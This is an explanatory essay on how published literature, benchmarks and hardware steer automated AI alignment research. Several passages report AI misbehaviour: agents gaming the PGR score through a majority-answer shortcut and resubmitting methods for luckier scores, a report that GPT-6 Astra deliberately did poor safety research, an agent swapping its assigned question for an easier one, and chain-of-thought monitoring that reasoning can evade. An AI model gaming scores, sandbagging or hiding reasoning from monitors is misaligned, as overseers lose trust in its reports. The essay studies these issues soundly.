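Chance could explain part of the contrast. The April comparison had one team on each side, while the August comparisons had 30 runs or seven teams. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because the April gap was almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and agents also converged in the development runs with ready-made ideas. But the true benefit of distinct directions could be considerably smaller than it appeared in April.

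The main tests also made different comparisons. The April test compared a team with different starting points to a team without them. The 60 runs in August compared teams that all shared one human idea with teams that had none. A shared idea adds content but no diversity, so its failure to help does not contradict the April result. Only the jailbreak teams with five different ideas come close to repeating the April test, and their extra diversity soon disappeared.

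The April agents received a vague direction, and the August agents received a complete method. An agent can implement a complete method, get a low score and move on. It can't reject "use interpretability tools" as easily, because there is always another interpretability method to try. Vague directions might therefore keep agents working on different ideas for longer, which would explain why diversity lasted in April and faded in August. April's poor results with ready-made ideas fit this explanation.

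This explanation is incomplete. If finished ideas were harmful in themselves, the guided teams in August should have done worse than the unguided ones, but they did about equally well. Being allowed to switch ideas may have protected them, since April's agents lost much of their time sticking with ideas that had already failed. April's ready-made ideas may also have been less varied than ideas from 28 different people, because Claude wrote them. Giving the jailbreak teams five vague directions instead of five finished methods would test the explanation directly.

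**Different models.** Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 used in April, and a better researcher may need less guidance. The newer model's teams also settled on one family, so any advantage didn't come from wider exploration, but the model might have chosen a better family to begin with. Neither study ran both models on the same task, so this explanation is untested.

The tasks also differed. Convergence hurts results when agents settle on a worse family of methods than the ones they ignore. This seems to have happened in April, when the undirected team concentrated on approaches such as self-training and stopped below 0.69, while methods from other families reached 0.75 or more. The August failures were well studied, and researchers had already published methods that worked on them. If the obvious method is also one of the best, convergence does little harm. The novelty filter is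 some evidence against this explanation, because it led to a higher benchmark score on sycophancy and a safer model on power seeking.

The literature survey may have made the human ideas redundant. August's agents had a survey of general safety training, the specific failure, its causes and recent related work, while April's agents had none. The August researchers had written papers in the same field, so their ideas often overlapped with what the agents could already read. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure, so a team given the human idea started from much the same place as a team without it.

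The task and the survey explain the results best, although no experiment has varied either one while keeping the rest constant. They explain why there was no benefit in August without assuming that finished ideas are harmful or that Opus 4.8 has better judgement. They also suggest that distinct directions would be most useful on problems with little established literature. Much of alignment research fits this description, including areas where neither study could have been run because benchmarks don't exist yet.

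### What the unguided agents still received

The August comparison tested whether one more idea, from one researcher with a day to think, improves on the published work of many others. Agents with and without a human starting point read the same literature, so Chen and colleagues write that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help". They explicitly reject the conclusion that agents no longer need human research. They also note that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that researchers at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

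The unguided teams also received other human input. Their briefing included a short hint for improving the score on each benchmark, such as answering using only what the passage states for a benchmark on hallucination. The experimenters also decided which side effects would disqualify a method. In week-long runs on two larger models, most rejected methods failed because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and some of them had far higher safety scores than the winner. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring rejected method reached 48 on the combined safety measure, against about 22 for the winner. A different limit on refusals would have produced a different winner from the same agents' ideas.

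Removing the survey would not free the agents from human influence either. The sycophancy team that had neither internet access nor a survey still closed 20.7% of the gap, presumably by drawing on what Opus 4.8 had learned about alignment methods from its training data.

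## How the existing alignment literature shapes what AI researchers try

An automated researcher can get ideas from its model's training text, papers it finds by searching, surveys by other agents, and code it can copy. All four come largely from what people have published, but each steers the researcher towards a different part of it. Famous papers are easier for a model to recall, papers that share a query's wording are easier to find, and methods with working code are easier to try.

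### What alignment researchers have published

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the research group Arb, covers the year to November 30, 2025. Arb collected more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations, kept about 700, and sorted them into research agendas. Adding up the listed outputs gives roughly 200 for interpretability, 180 for evaluations, 65 for theory, and 25 for methods in which AI systems supervise or explain other AI systems. Some works appear under several agendas, so these totals are approximate.

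The number of outputs varies even more between individual agendas. Red-teaming, or attacking current models to see what they do, has 57 outputs. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate interpretable features, has 44. Debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a judge can tell which claims are true, has 6, and weak-to-strong generalisation has 4. The review's web page *Orthodox Problems* counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification.

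These counts partly reflect what is easy to publish. The review's writers admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write papers about. They used only public information, which excluded private documents and chat servers. Much of what they missed is probably inside AI companies. They estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which improves models by optimising their outputs, yet they list only 18 outputs for its two branches. The review's page on weak-to-strong generalisation gives an estimate of 2 to 20 staff. An agent that used paper counts to judge how much work an agenda had received would therefore badly underestimate the companies' own training work. It would also know little about what those teams tried without success.

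Published methods can rest on assumptions that an agent has no reason to examine. Steering, which Chen and colleagues' agents often used to reduce sycophancy, is one example. The review's page *Inference-time: Steering* lists the beliefs behind this agenda, including that models don't develop goals of their own during training, that deceiving people without practice is hard, and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. These assumptions matter little when the aim is to make a small model less flattering, but they are very important for deciding whether steering would work on a far more capable one.

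An agenda can be automated even when its literature is small. Weak-to-strong generalisation is one of the smallest agendas in the review, but Anthropic chose it for the April experiment because its results could be scored clearly. The size of a literature probably matters more once people have set the problem and an agent is looking for a method.

### What a model remembers

Language models recall famous papers far more readily than obscure ones. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues removed the 3,066 references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest, from memory, a source for each citation in the introductions. About 64% of the suggestions were real papers. The median real suggestion had 1,326 more citations than the median reference the human writers chose. The difference remained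 after the researchers accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue.

A larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), found the same preference for highly cited papers in every field it examined. The researchers gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it for as many references as each paper contained, 274,951 in all. Around 90% of the suggested references that existed were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' original references.

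One possible explanation is that models invent references when they can't remember an obscure paper, which leaves the famous ones in the sample. To test this, Algaba and colleagues compared the suggested references that exist with an equal number of each paper's most-cited human references. The suggested references still had more citations.

In the urn model, this would correspond to stronger increasing returns when research starts from a model's memory than from a person's reading. But citations to individual papers are only a rough proxy for projects in an agenda. A famous paper can also lead an agent in an unusual direction, so the studies don't show how narrow the resulting research would be. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises some evidence on this from earlier work by Tian and colleagues, who found that models' recommendations focused on incremental rather than highly disruptive research.

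### Search, surveys and code

Searching gives an agent access to papers its model didn't retain from training, but a person or program still has to choose the query and rank the results. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a typical literature tool, which searches by keyword and by similarity of meaning, then uses a language model to reorder the results. This favours papers that describe the problem in the same terms as the query. An agent that searches for ways to train away sycophancy may never see a paper about raters who can't recognise a wrong answer, even if that paper concerns the same failure.

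Access to search doesn't necessarily change how a model uses the literature either. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences, all newer than the training data of the six models they tested. They removed about 64,000 sentences that contained citations. For each gap, they gave a model the neighbouring sentences, the section heading and some details of the paper, and had it write a new sentence with the same number of citations. Another model classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it.

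Humans wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the models. The models turned originally contrasting sentences into supporting ones in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases and made the opposite change in at most 7.6%. The models also preferred more famous work, especially when they cited it in support of a claim. The papers they disagreed with were on average 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the papers that humans disagreed with. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search left its tone essentially unchanged.

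This matters most for surveys written by agents, because other agents may read the survey instead of the papers. If a survey describes a sycophancy benchmark accurately but leaves out a recent paper showing that the benchmark misses an important case, every agent that starts from the survey will overrate the benchmark. Each of Chen and colleagues' teams worked from a shared survey, but nobody has checked those surveys for missing criticism. Liu and colleagues tested sentence-writing with older models, so the size of the problem in automated alignment research is still unknown.

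Surveys can also contain work that doesn't exist. After *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* was published, a commenter whose group appeared in it reported that a language model seemed to have invented the three titles in the group's entry, although the links were correct. The entry also cited a critique at a placeholder address. The review's writers told another reader that they had written the text themselves and had disclosed their specific uses of language models.

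People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models did so in 1.6% or less. Alignment is a small field where many researchers know each other, so an agent might notice useful work by strangers that a human would overlook.

Code affects the choice later, when an agent decides which methods are practical to try. A method with a working implementation takes little effort to reproduce, while a theoretical proposal may need weeks of work before anyone can test it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. If other automated research follows this pattern, later agents will find it easier to build on a method than to check whether its reported result was sound.

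### Old ideas that look new

An agent may also propose an existing method without recognising it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 research documents written by AI systems. The researchers generated 36 of the documents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and code from a well-known earlier study. The other 14 were examples that the developers of two such systems had chosen to publish.

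The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original idea, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the earlier papers' authors to check the high scores. They confirmed a score of 5 for 14% of the documents and a score of 4 for another 10%. Including cases where they couldn't reach the earlier authors, 36% of the documents scored 4 or 5. The experts rated only two of the 50 documents as completely original.

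In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, human reviewers, who weren't looking for copying, had rated proposals from the same system as more novel than proposals by people. In the system's own check, a model searched for similar papers and compared the ten closest with the proposal. This removed only about 1% of proposals, and some of the documents that received a 5 had passed it.

The 50 documents included no human proposals, so the study can't show whether AI systems restate old work more often than people do. Experts who expect copying may also find more of it, although confirmation from the original authors reduces this concern. The models are now old, and the study covered language processing rather than alignment. Still, experts may need to search the literature carefully before anyone treats an apparently new direction as a departure from it. Of the systems that Ding and colleagues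 examined, only 38% had any reported method for checking novelty.

Repeating earlier work wastes effort if the original result was clear, but it can be useful if the original test was poor. An agent that unknowingly repeats a method might show that the method fails on a newer model, or that it works after all. However, readers may mistake the repeat for independent support, or for evidence that agents are exploring more widely than they are.

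### Can a model leave the assumptions of its training text?

Some critics doubt that language models can do more than rearrange the ideas they were trained on. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) distinguishes searching for an explanation within a set of assumptions from changing the assumptions themselves. It cites related work by Zahavy, who used the example of Einstein's discovery of general relativity to argue that models manipulate the language of physics without the bodily experience that gives it meaning.

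This claim is hard to test on an ordinary model, because the model has already read about the discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of competing explanations from three episodes in the history of science and two invented ones. The model had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the evidence, such as Einstein's account of moving bodies rather than Lorentz's account based on the aether. It was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their real names, but only 48% of the time, about chance, when every name was replaced. Even then, it recognised relativity every time, because the algebra revealed the answer.

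Training a model only on old text avoids this problem in principle. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), De Bernardis trained a 110-million-parameter model on general English books after filtering out modern astronomy. He then trained a copy further on works from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*. He gave each model sentence openings, such as one about why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and collected 1,680 continuations.

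A moving Earth came up in 5.7% of continuations from the copy trained on old astronomy and 8.3% of those from the model without those texts, so the idea probably didn't come from reworking Ptolemy. The general books included fairly recent ones, and De Bernardis could not guarantee that the filter had caught every indirect reference. About 94% of the continuations were only partly coherent, and neither model developed a moving Earth into a stable theory.

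His second experiment may be more relevant to research agendas. He trained an existing model with about 7 billion parameters on the same early astronomy. This made it much more likely to explain the sky with celestial spheres and epicycles, the small circles ancient astronomers used to account for planetary motion. Its answers also placed the Earth at the centre more often, but mainly because it used the old vocabulary more often. Among answers in the same vocabulary, the split between Earth-centred and Sun-centred stayed about the same. Similarly, a model trained mostly on text about preference training might keep explaining alignment failures as rating errors without ever concluding that the alternatives are wrong.

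Larger models trained on historical text could provide better tests. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. The project's download page offers a model trained on modern text, with the same design and training compute, so researchers can separate the effect of the text from the effect of size. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) introduces a model of about 7 billion parameters trained on text from before 1913, and treats leaks of later knowledge as one of the main difficulties.

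A model's apparent discovery can be meaningless if the answer leaked into its training data. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained to work out why 19th-century physics fails to explain observations such as the photoelectric effect. Its developer reports a physics score of 0.58 and lists a base model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. But according to the description of a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard 22-billion-token version includes some later text. The model also had help that cleaner data wouldn't remove, because someone who knows modern physics chose which contradictions to show it, and finding the right contradiction was part of the original discovery.

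A failure by one of these models is therefore weak evidence that larger models can't leave their assumptions, and a success would need careful checks for leaks. The historical tests are also stricter than most alignment work requires, because the model has to find an agenda that nobody has written down. An agent that has read about debate, interpretability and agent foundations doesn't have to invent a new agenda to leave preference training, because people have already described several.

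### Text about AI can also change a model's behaviour

Alignment papers and stories about AI can affect how a model behaves as well as which research ideas it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI, then had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, adding synthetic stories about misaligned AI raised it to 51%, and adding stories about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On questions with no matching stories, the misaligned examples made no difference, while the aligned ones reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. After further training for safety and helpfulness, and when prompted to behave well, the model given aligned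 stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model given misaligned stories also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, possibly because the earlier examples made the bad behaviour easier to train away. The study didn't measure which research methods a model would propose, but it suggests that developers needn't remove alignment research from training data to get better behaviour, since adding good examples worked much better than filtering.

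### What agents gain from the literature

People who favour automation can reply that the existing literature is mostly knowledge, and that an agent without it would spend its time rediscovering things. Famous papers are often famous because their methods work. Algaba and colleagues also found that the references GPT-4o suggested were about as relevant to each paper's content as the ones humans had chosen. Chen and colleagues' agents, working on sycophancy, started from a published intervention and improved it, as human researchers often do.

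Some results also take far too much compute to reproduce. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. An agent limited to training a small model for 30 minutes cannot repeat such an experiment, but it can read the result and choose a better experiment to run next.

This reply is strongest where papers report what failed as well as what worked, and under what conditions. If five teams have privately tried a method and given up, an agent can't learn that from the literature and may become the sixth to try it. The reply is also a better argument for using the papers' findings than for copying how researchers divided their time. Arb's review lists more than nine times as many outputs for red-teaming as for debate, but that is little evidence of which would benefit more from the next experiment. An agent could learn from good summaries of both agendas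 without giving red-teaming nine times the attention.

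## Metrics and benchmarks that define the problem in advance

Before automated researchers start work, someone decides which behaviour counts as a failure and finds a proxy that a program can measure. The agents then optimise the proxy without revisiting the original decision. For example, Chen and colleagues defined deception as a model under pressure stating something it knows to be false. A model that misleads with true statements doesn't fail by this definition, and neither does one that lies without pressure.

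### From a question about supervision to a score

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues designed performance gap recovered (PGR) to study how people could supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, a question nobody could test directly. Earlier researchers had either used theory and toy problems or studied people supervising current models, which avoids the hardest part. Burns and colleagues instead had a small model label a larger model's training examples in place of a human supervisor.

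They tested this on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and data for predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that reinforced its confidence in its own predictions. Results on the ChatGPT data were much poorer.

Burns and colleagues considered the setup provisional and made improving its realism a priority. They warned that strong benchmark performance alone would not justify trusting a method in high-stakes settings, because people would also need to understand when and why it works.

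Other researchers adopted the setup largely unchanged. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) applied it to image recognition and found that the basic method's PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the same training procedure and score. By April 2026, agents were working to raise PGR, with unlimited access to scores. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

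### What the analogy assumes

Using a small model to represent a human supervisor assumes that the two make similar mistakes. Burns and colleagues doubted this. A future model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it might copy its supervisors' errors instead of using its own knowledge. Today's large models have had little training in imitating small ones, so the experiment may be easier than the real problem.

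The analogy also assumes that the stronger model already has the knowledge needed to answer and that training only has to draw it out. Large models were trained, at least indirectly, on human discussions of many of the test questions. Knowledge beyond the human level might never have appeared in any text, and could be harder to draw out.

Computing PGR also requires correct answers, both to train the model that sets the ceiling and to score the results. People won't have these answers for tasks they can't evaluate, which are the tasks that motivated the research. On chat tasks, the "correct" answers largely record which reply people preferred, so if raters like flattery, a student that learns to favour flattering replies gets a higher PGR. Researchers designed PGR for scalable oversight, but using it can bring back preference training's assumption that people recognise good behaviour.

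As one check, Burns and colleagues proposed having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results looked similar. People have known about these weaknesses since 2023, so continuing to rely on PGR would be a third-degree error if researchers could build a better test at reasonable cost.

### The benchmark lottery

A method can win because of which tests people happened to choose. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured this effect using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. They re-ranked about 55 models using their scores on only four tasks at a time. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three models differed from one another.

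Researchers' choice of tests can make the problem worse, because reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks and researchers learn to include them. Dehghani and colleagues found that every highly cited paper (more than 500 citations) on improving pretrained language models used an earlier benchmark called GLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve relating two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Other equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged different designs.

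Established methods also benefit from years of tuning, shared code and reusable models, so a completely new approach tends to score lower at first even if it has more potential. In the urn model, this advantage strengthens increasing returns. Automated researchers could reduce it by tuning new methods with little effort, but they would still tune them to the existing benchmark.

Chen and colleagues reduced their agents' dependence on the choice of any single benchmark by using several for each failure. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three different ways. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. But the scores were combined with a geometric mean, so a zero on one benchmark cancels the gains on all the others. This rule would reject a method that eliminated one form of sycophancy and left another unchanged, even if the method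 would be valuable in combination with other methods.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In the April experiment, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model always to choose it. This raised PGR without using the weak teacher at all, so the higher score was not evidence of how a weak supervisor could guide a stronger system. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the shortcuts the agents found. The same patterns also worked on problems from a different source, so testing on those problems didn't expose the shortcuts.

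The harm depends on the kind of error in the score. If a method's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, the top scorer among 150 methods will on average be 1.9 standard deviations of true quality better than a typical method. Its score will make that advantage look twice as large. The top scorer among 15,000 will on average be 2.8 standard deviations better, so a larger search finds a better method even though the score still exaggerates its quality.

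Suppose one method in a thousand also exploits a shortcut that adds five units to its score and nothing to its quality. A search of 150 methods usually includes none of these, and the winner's average quality falls only slightly, to about 1.7. A search of 15,000 includes about fifteen, and one of them almost always wins. The winner's average quality is then about 1.2, so a hundred times more research has produced a worse result. In this case, the extra automated research amplifies a flaw that a small human team might never have encountered.

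Some evidence suggests that agents' gains aren't mostly of this kind. In the August study, models did better on Petri's simulated conversations as their benchmark scores rose, although the agents were not optimising for Petri. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies of popular datasets and machine-learning competitions in which repeated use of a test set did less damage than theory had suggested. So choosing the wrong thing to measure may be a bigger problem than overfitting to a good measure, particularly since new test questions of the same kind won't reveal it.

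### Problems that nobody can score

Some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents then have nothing to optimise, even though such failures could become dangerous in more capable models. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Agents that get a score after 30 minutes of training can try hundreds of ideas, but they could try far fewer if every test took a week. Progress on problems that are slow to test may therefore fall behind progress in AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

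Conceptual questions are harder still to score. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article published in November by the research organisation Forethought, divides the field according to what automation would require:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, given an idea of what alignment researchers are aiming for.
- Conceptual research improves people's understanding of what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
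- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training.

Most of the August study was empirical research, but Claude Sonnet 5's work on Claude Opus 4.8 was direct.

Cotton-Barratt counts designing metrics as conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments usually do it and often find it the hardest part. He does so because automation could easily separate designing metrics from running experiments. AI companies are already building agents that run experiments, because the same skills improve AI capabilities. Deciding what an experiment should measure requires judgement, and there is no verifiable signal of progress to train that judgement on. He expects agents may do a great deal of empirical work before they can do good conceptual work, which would make it more urgent for people to specify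 better targets.

This order of events would give early human framings more influence, at least for a time, because agents would quickly exhaust the methods that raise scores on existing metrics while still depending on people to create new metrics.

### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do when they have no set metric to improve. They took research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented GPUs to write a paper on each question. An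 author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' version.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the human researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on personas had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods but stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours. It then changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. The reviewer called this "proof by example" because the argument rested on a few failed attempts.

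Another AI agent reviewed the two agents' drafts about fifteen times. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a different approach. Hill-climbing doesn't work well unless an agent can tell which changes help. A benchmark can show that a change has closed another 3% of a gap, but repeated "weak reject" reviews give an agent much less guidance.

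This is early evidence from two questions, though a further run on the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a lack of creativity, and others blamed "epistemic lock-in", in which agents stay committed to an early conclusion.

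Both this study and the August study used Opus 4.8, but the agents in August competed against at most a day's human work, while the agents here had to match months of it. The difference in results therefore overstates how much a fixed score helps. It still suggests that a human-designed metric gives agents both a direction and judgements about partial success, which they don't yet make well themselves.

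### When agents write the metrics

If later agents invent their own metrics, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, early human choices will matter less directly. For example, an agent could notice that a sycophancy benchmark covers only factual disagreements and add cases where users ask for praise.

But an agent that both sets the target and pursues it can make the target easier. The agent that decided its detector was impossible did something similar when it replaced a question it couldn't answer with one it could, apparently without intending to deceive. A separate agent could write the metrics, although it might share the first agent's blind spots if both ran on the same model.

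Chen and colleagues propose two ways for people and agents to share the work. In the first, people supply a few examples of a newly discovered failure, and an AI system turns them into a realistic scenario that the target model can't easily recognise as a test. People would still have to notice the failure first. In the second, developers train a model to predict failures before they appear. They could score its predictions using past models, by giving it only what they knew about one generation and checking whether it predicted the failures of the next. This would turn part of a conceptual problem into one with a measurable answer. However, the record of past failures contains only those that people noticed and thought worth recording, so the predictive model could learn to miss the same kinds of failure that people missed.

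### The case for more benchmarks

Some people think alignment has too few benchmarks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, proposes one large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. Existing tests cover particular skills, such as auditing a model for hidden behaviour. AI companies already use benchmarks to improve their models at capabilities research, and the post argues that safety research will fall behind without equally good ones. A public leaderboard could make companies compete to build the best safety researcher. It could also show people which tasks they can delegate to which models, and help them notice when a model deliberately does poor safety research. The post cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra had done this.

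frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which metrics are worth raising, and that some questions resist scoring, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The hope is that automating the measurable tasks would free researchers to work on these.

The history of benchmarks gives some reason to worry that a popular benchmark would also lock in today's framing. Researchers came to treat SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, as almost compulsory. They later found that a model could often choose the right label after reading only one of the two sentences. Dehghani and colleagues describe how researchers replace or extend worn-out benchmarks, as they did when they followed SNLI with a broader test, MultiNLI. But a new version can correct errors and add difficulty while keeping the same idea of what the field should measure.

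A broad safety benchmark would probably contain many jailbreak tasks and few conceptual ones, because jailbreaks are easier to score. If companies trained their agents on it, the agents would become better at the kinds of research that were already easiest to automate. Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research as well. This would require examples of conceptual work that experts agree are good or bad, but such work is hard to automate because experts disagree about what counts as progress.

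## Hardware and software that favour some research directions

Researchers can pursue an agenda only if the available hardware and software can run its experiments. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a scientific failure, and researchers may neglect it for decades.

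### Neural networks before and after graphics processors

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had used backpropagation, still the standard training method, to train deep convolutional networks, which process images. But deep networks didn't become mainstream research until the early 2010s, and Hooker attributes much of the delay to unsuitable hardware. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which general-purpose processors (CPUs) do slowly. Graphics processors (GPUs) can do many of these multiplications at once. But manufacturers had developed them for video games and animation, and researchers began to use them for other work only in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

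Software also held neural networks back. Into the 1990s, AI researchers mostly programmed in LISP and Prolog, which suit logical expressions much better than matrices. Researchers who learned these languages were therefore better prepared to work on symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules.

GPUs then put other ideas at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, a 2017 alternative to convolutional networks, include steps that aren't matrix multiplications. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. They might have disappointed researchers on any machine, so this doesn't prove that they lost because of hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could similarly disadvantage text diffusion, in which a model refines many words of a passage at once. A blog post from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects,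 adds that researchers may not notice how hardware favours some ideas until they need a different kind.

### Open models and short training runs

Much alignment research uses open-weight transformers, whose trained parameters anyone can download and then examine or retrain at low cost. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for example, investigates how language models count characters. Its experiments used twelve versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and ran on a machine with a 48-gigabyte GPU. Failures that appear only in much more capable models remain hard to study, because few people can inspect or train those models.

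Short training runs favour methods that adjust a finished model, such as preference optimisation and self-distillation. Chen and colleagues' agents could test one of these methods in about 30 minutes on one GPU. Changing what a model learns from the start takes far more GPU time. If the GPUs were equally fast, one of Tice and colleagues' training runs would use as much GPU time as about 40,000 half-hour tests, which is about 25 times the number of methods that the August agents proposed.

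Many of these training methods could work with a different architecture, but some would need reworking. Preference optimisation compares the probabilities a model assigns to two complete answers. If the model writes one token at a time, researchers can calculate each answer's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model fills in several positions at once, so researchers generally have to estimate the answer's probability.

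### Tools for looking inside transformers

Interpretability depends more heavily on architecture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the field's best-known software library, TransformerLens, lets researchers record a model's internal activations, change or remove them, and see how the output changes. This makes it easy to test which parts of a supported model produce a behaviour. But Dumas (2025) writes in *nnterp* that someone has to adapt the library by hand to each architecture, and that the adapted model can produce slightly different numbers from the original.

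Published components make some models easier to study than others. The experiments in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) required sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's activations into features people may be able to interpret. Ready-made autoencoders existed for all 42 layers of a Gemma 2 model, but the researchers had to train 60 themselves for the Llama and Qwen models.

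Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that Hooker co-wrote, found that researchers had developed and tested most current interpretability methods on transformers. A transformer has attention weights that show how strongly it connects each pair of tokens, whereas a state-space model such as Mamba carries information forward in a hidden state that it keeps updating. Researchers would therefore need new ways to trace how an earlier word affects a later one. Mamba has a library, MambaLens, but according to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), interpretability research has remained focused on transformers, so having a library doesn't guarantee that people will do this work.

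Even a change within the transformer family can make experiments harder to interpret. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks and sends each token to only a few of them. If a researcher alters an activation in one layer, later layers may send tokens to different subnetworks. The researcher then can't easily separate the direct effect of the alteration from the effect of the changed routing.

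But a new architecture wouldn't make all existing work useless. Research on circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) began with convolutional networks and later moved to transformers. Barez and colleagues also report that researchers have adapted steering and several other techniques to state-space models, with varying success.

### Readable chains of thought

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This gives alignment researchers an easy way to look for bad intentions, because another model can read the text and flag anything suspicious. They don't need interpretability tools, or even the model's parameters if its developer makes the text available.

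Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the transformer architecture. As a transformer produces each token, information moves up through a fixed number of layers. It can return to the lower layers only through tokens the model has already generated. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which current models usually write in ordinary language. The text can still omit the incriminating part of the reasoning, and a harmful action that requires little reasoning may not appear in it at all.

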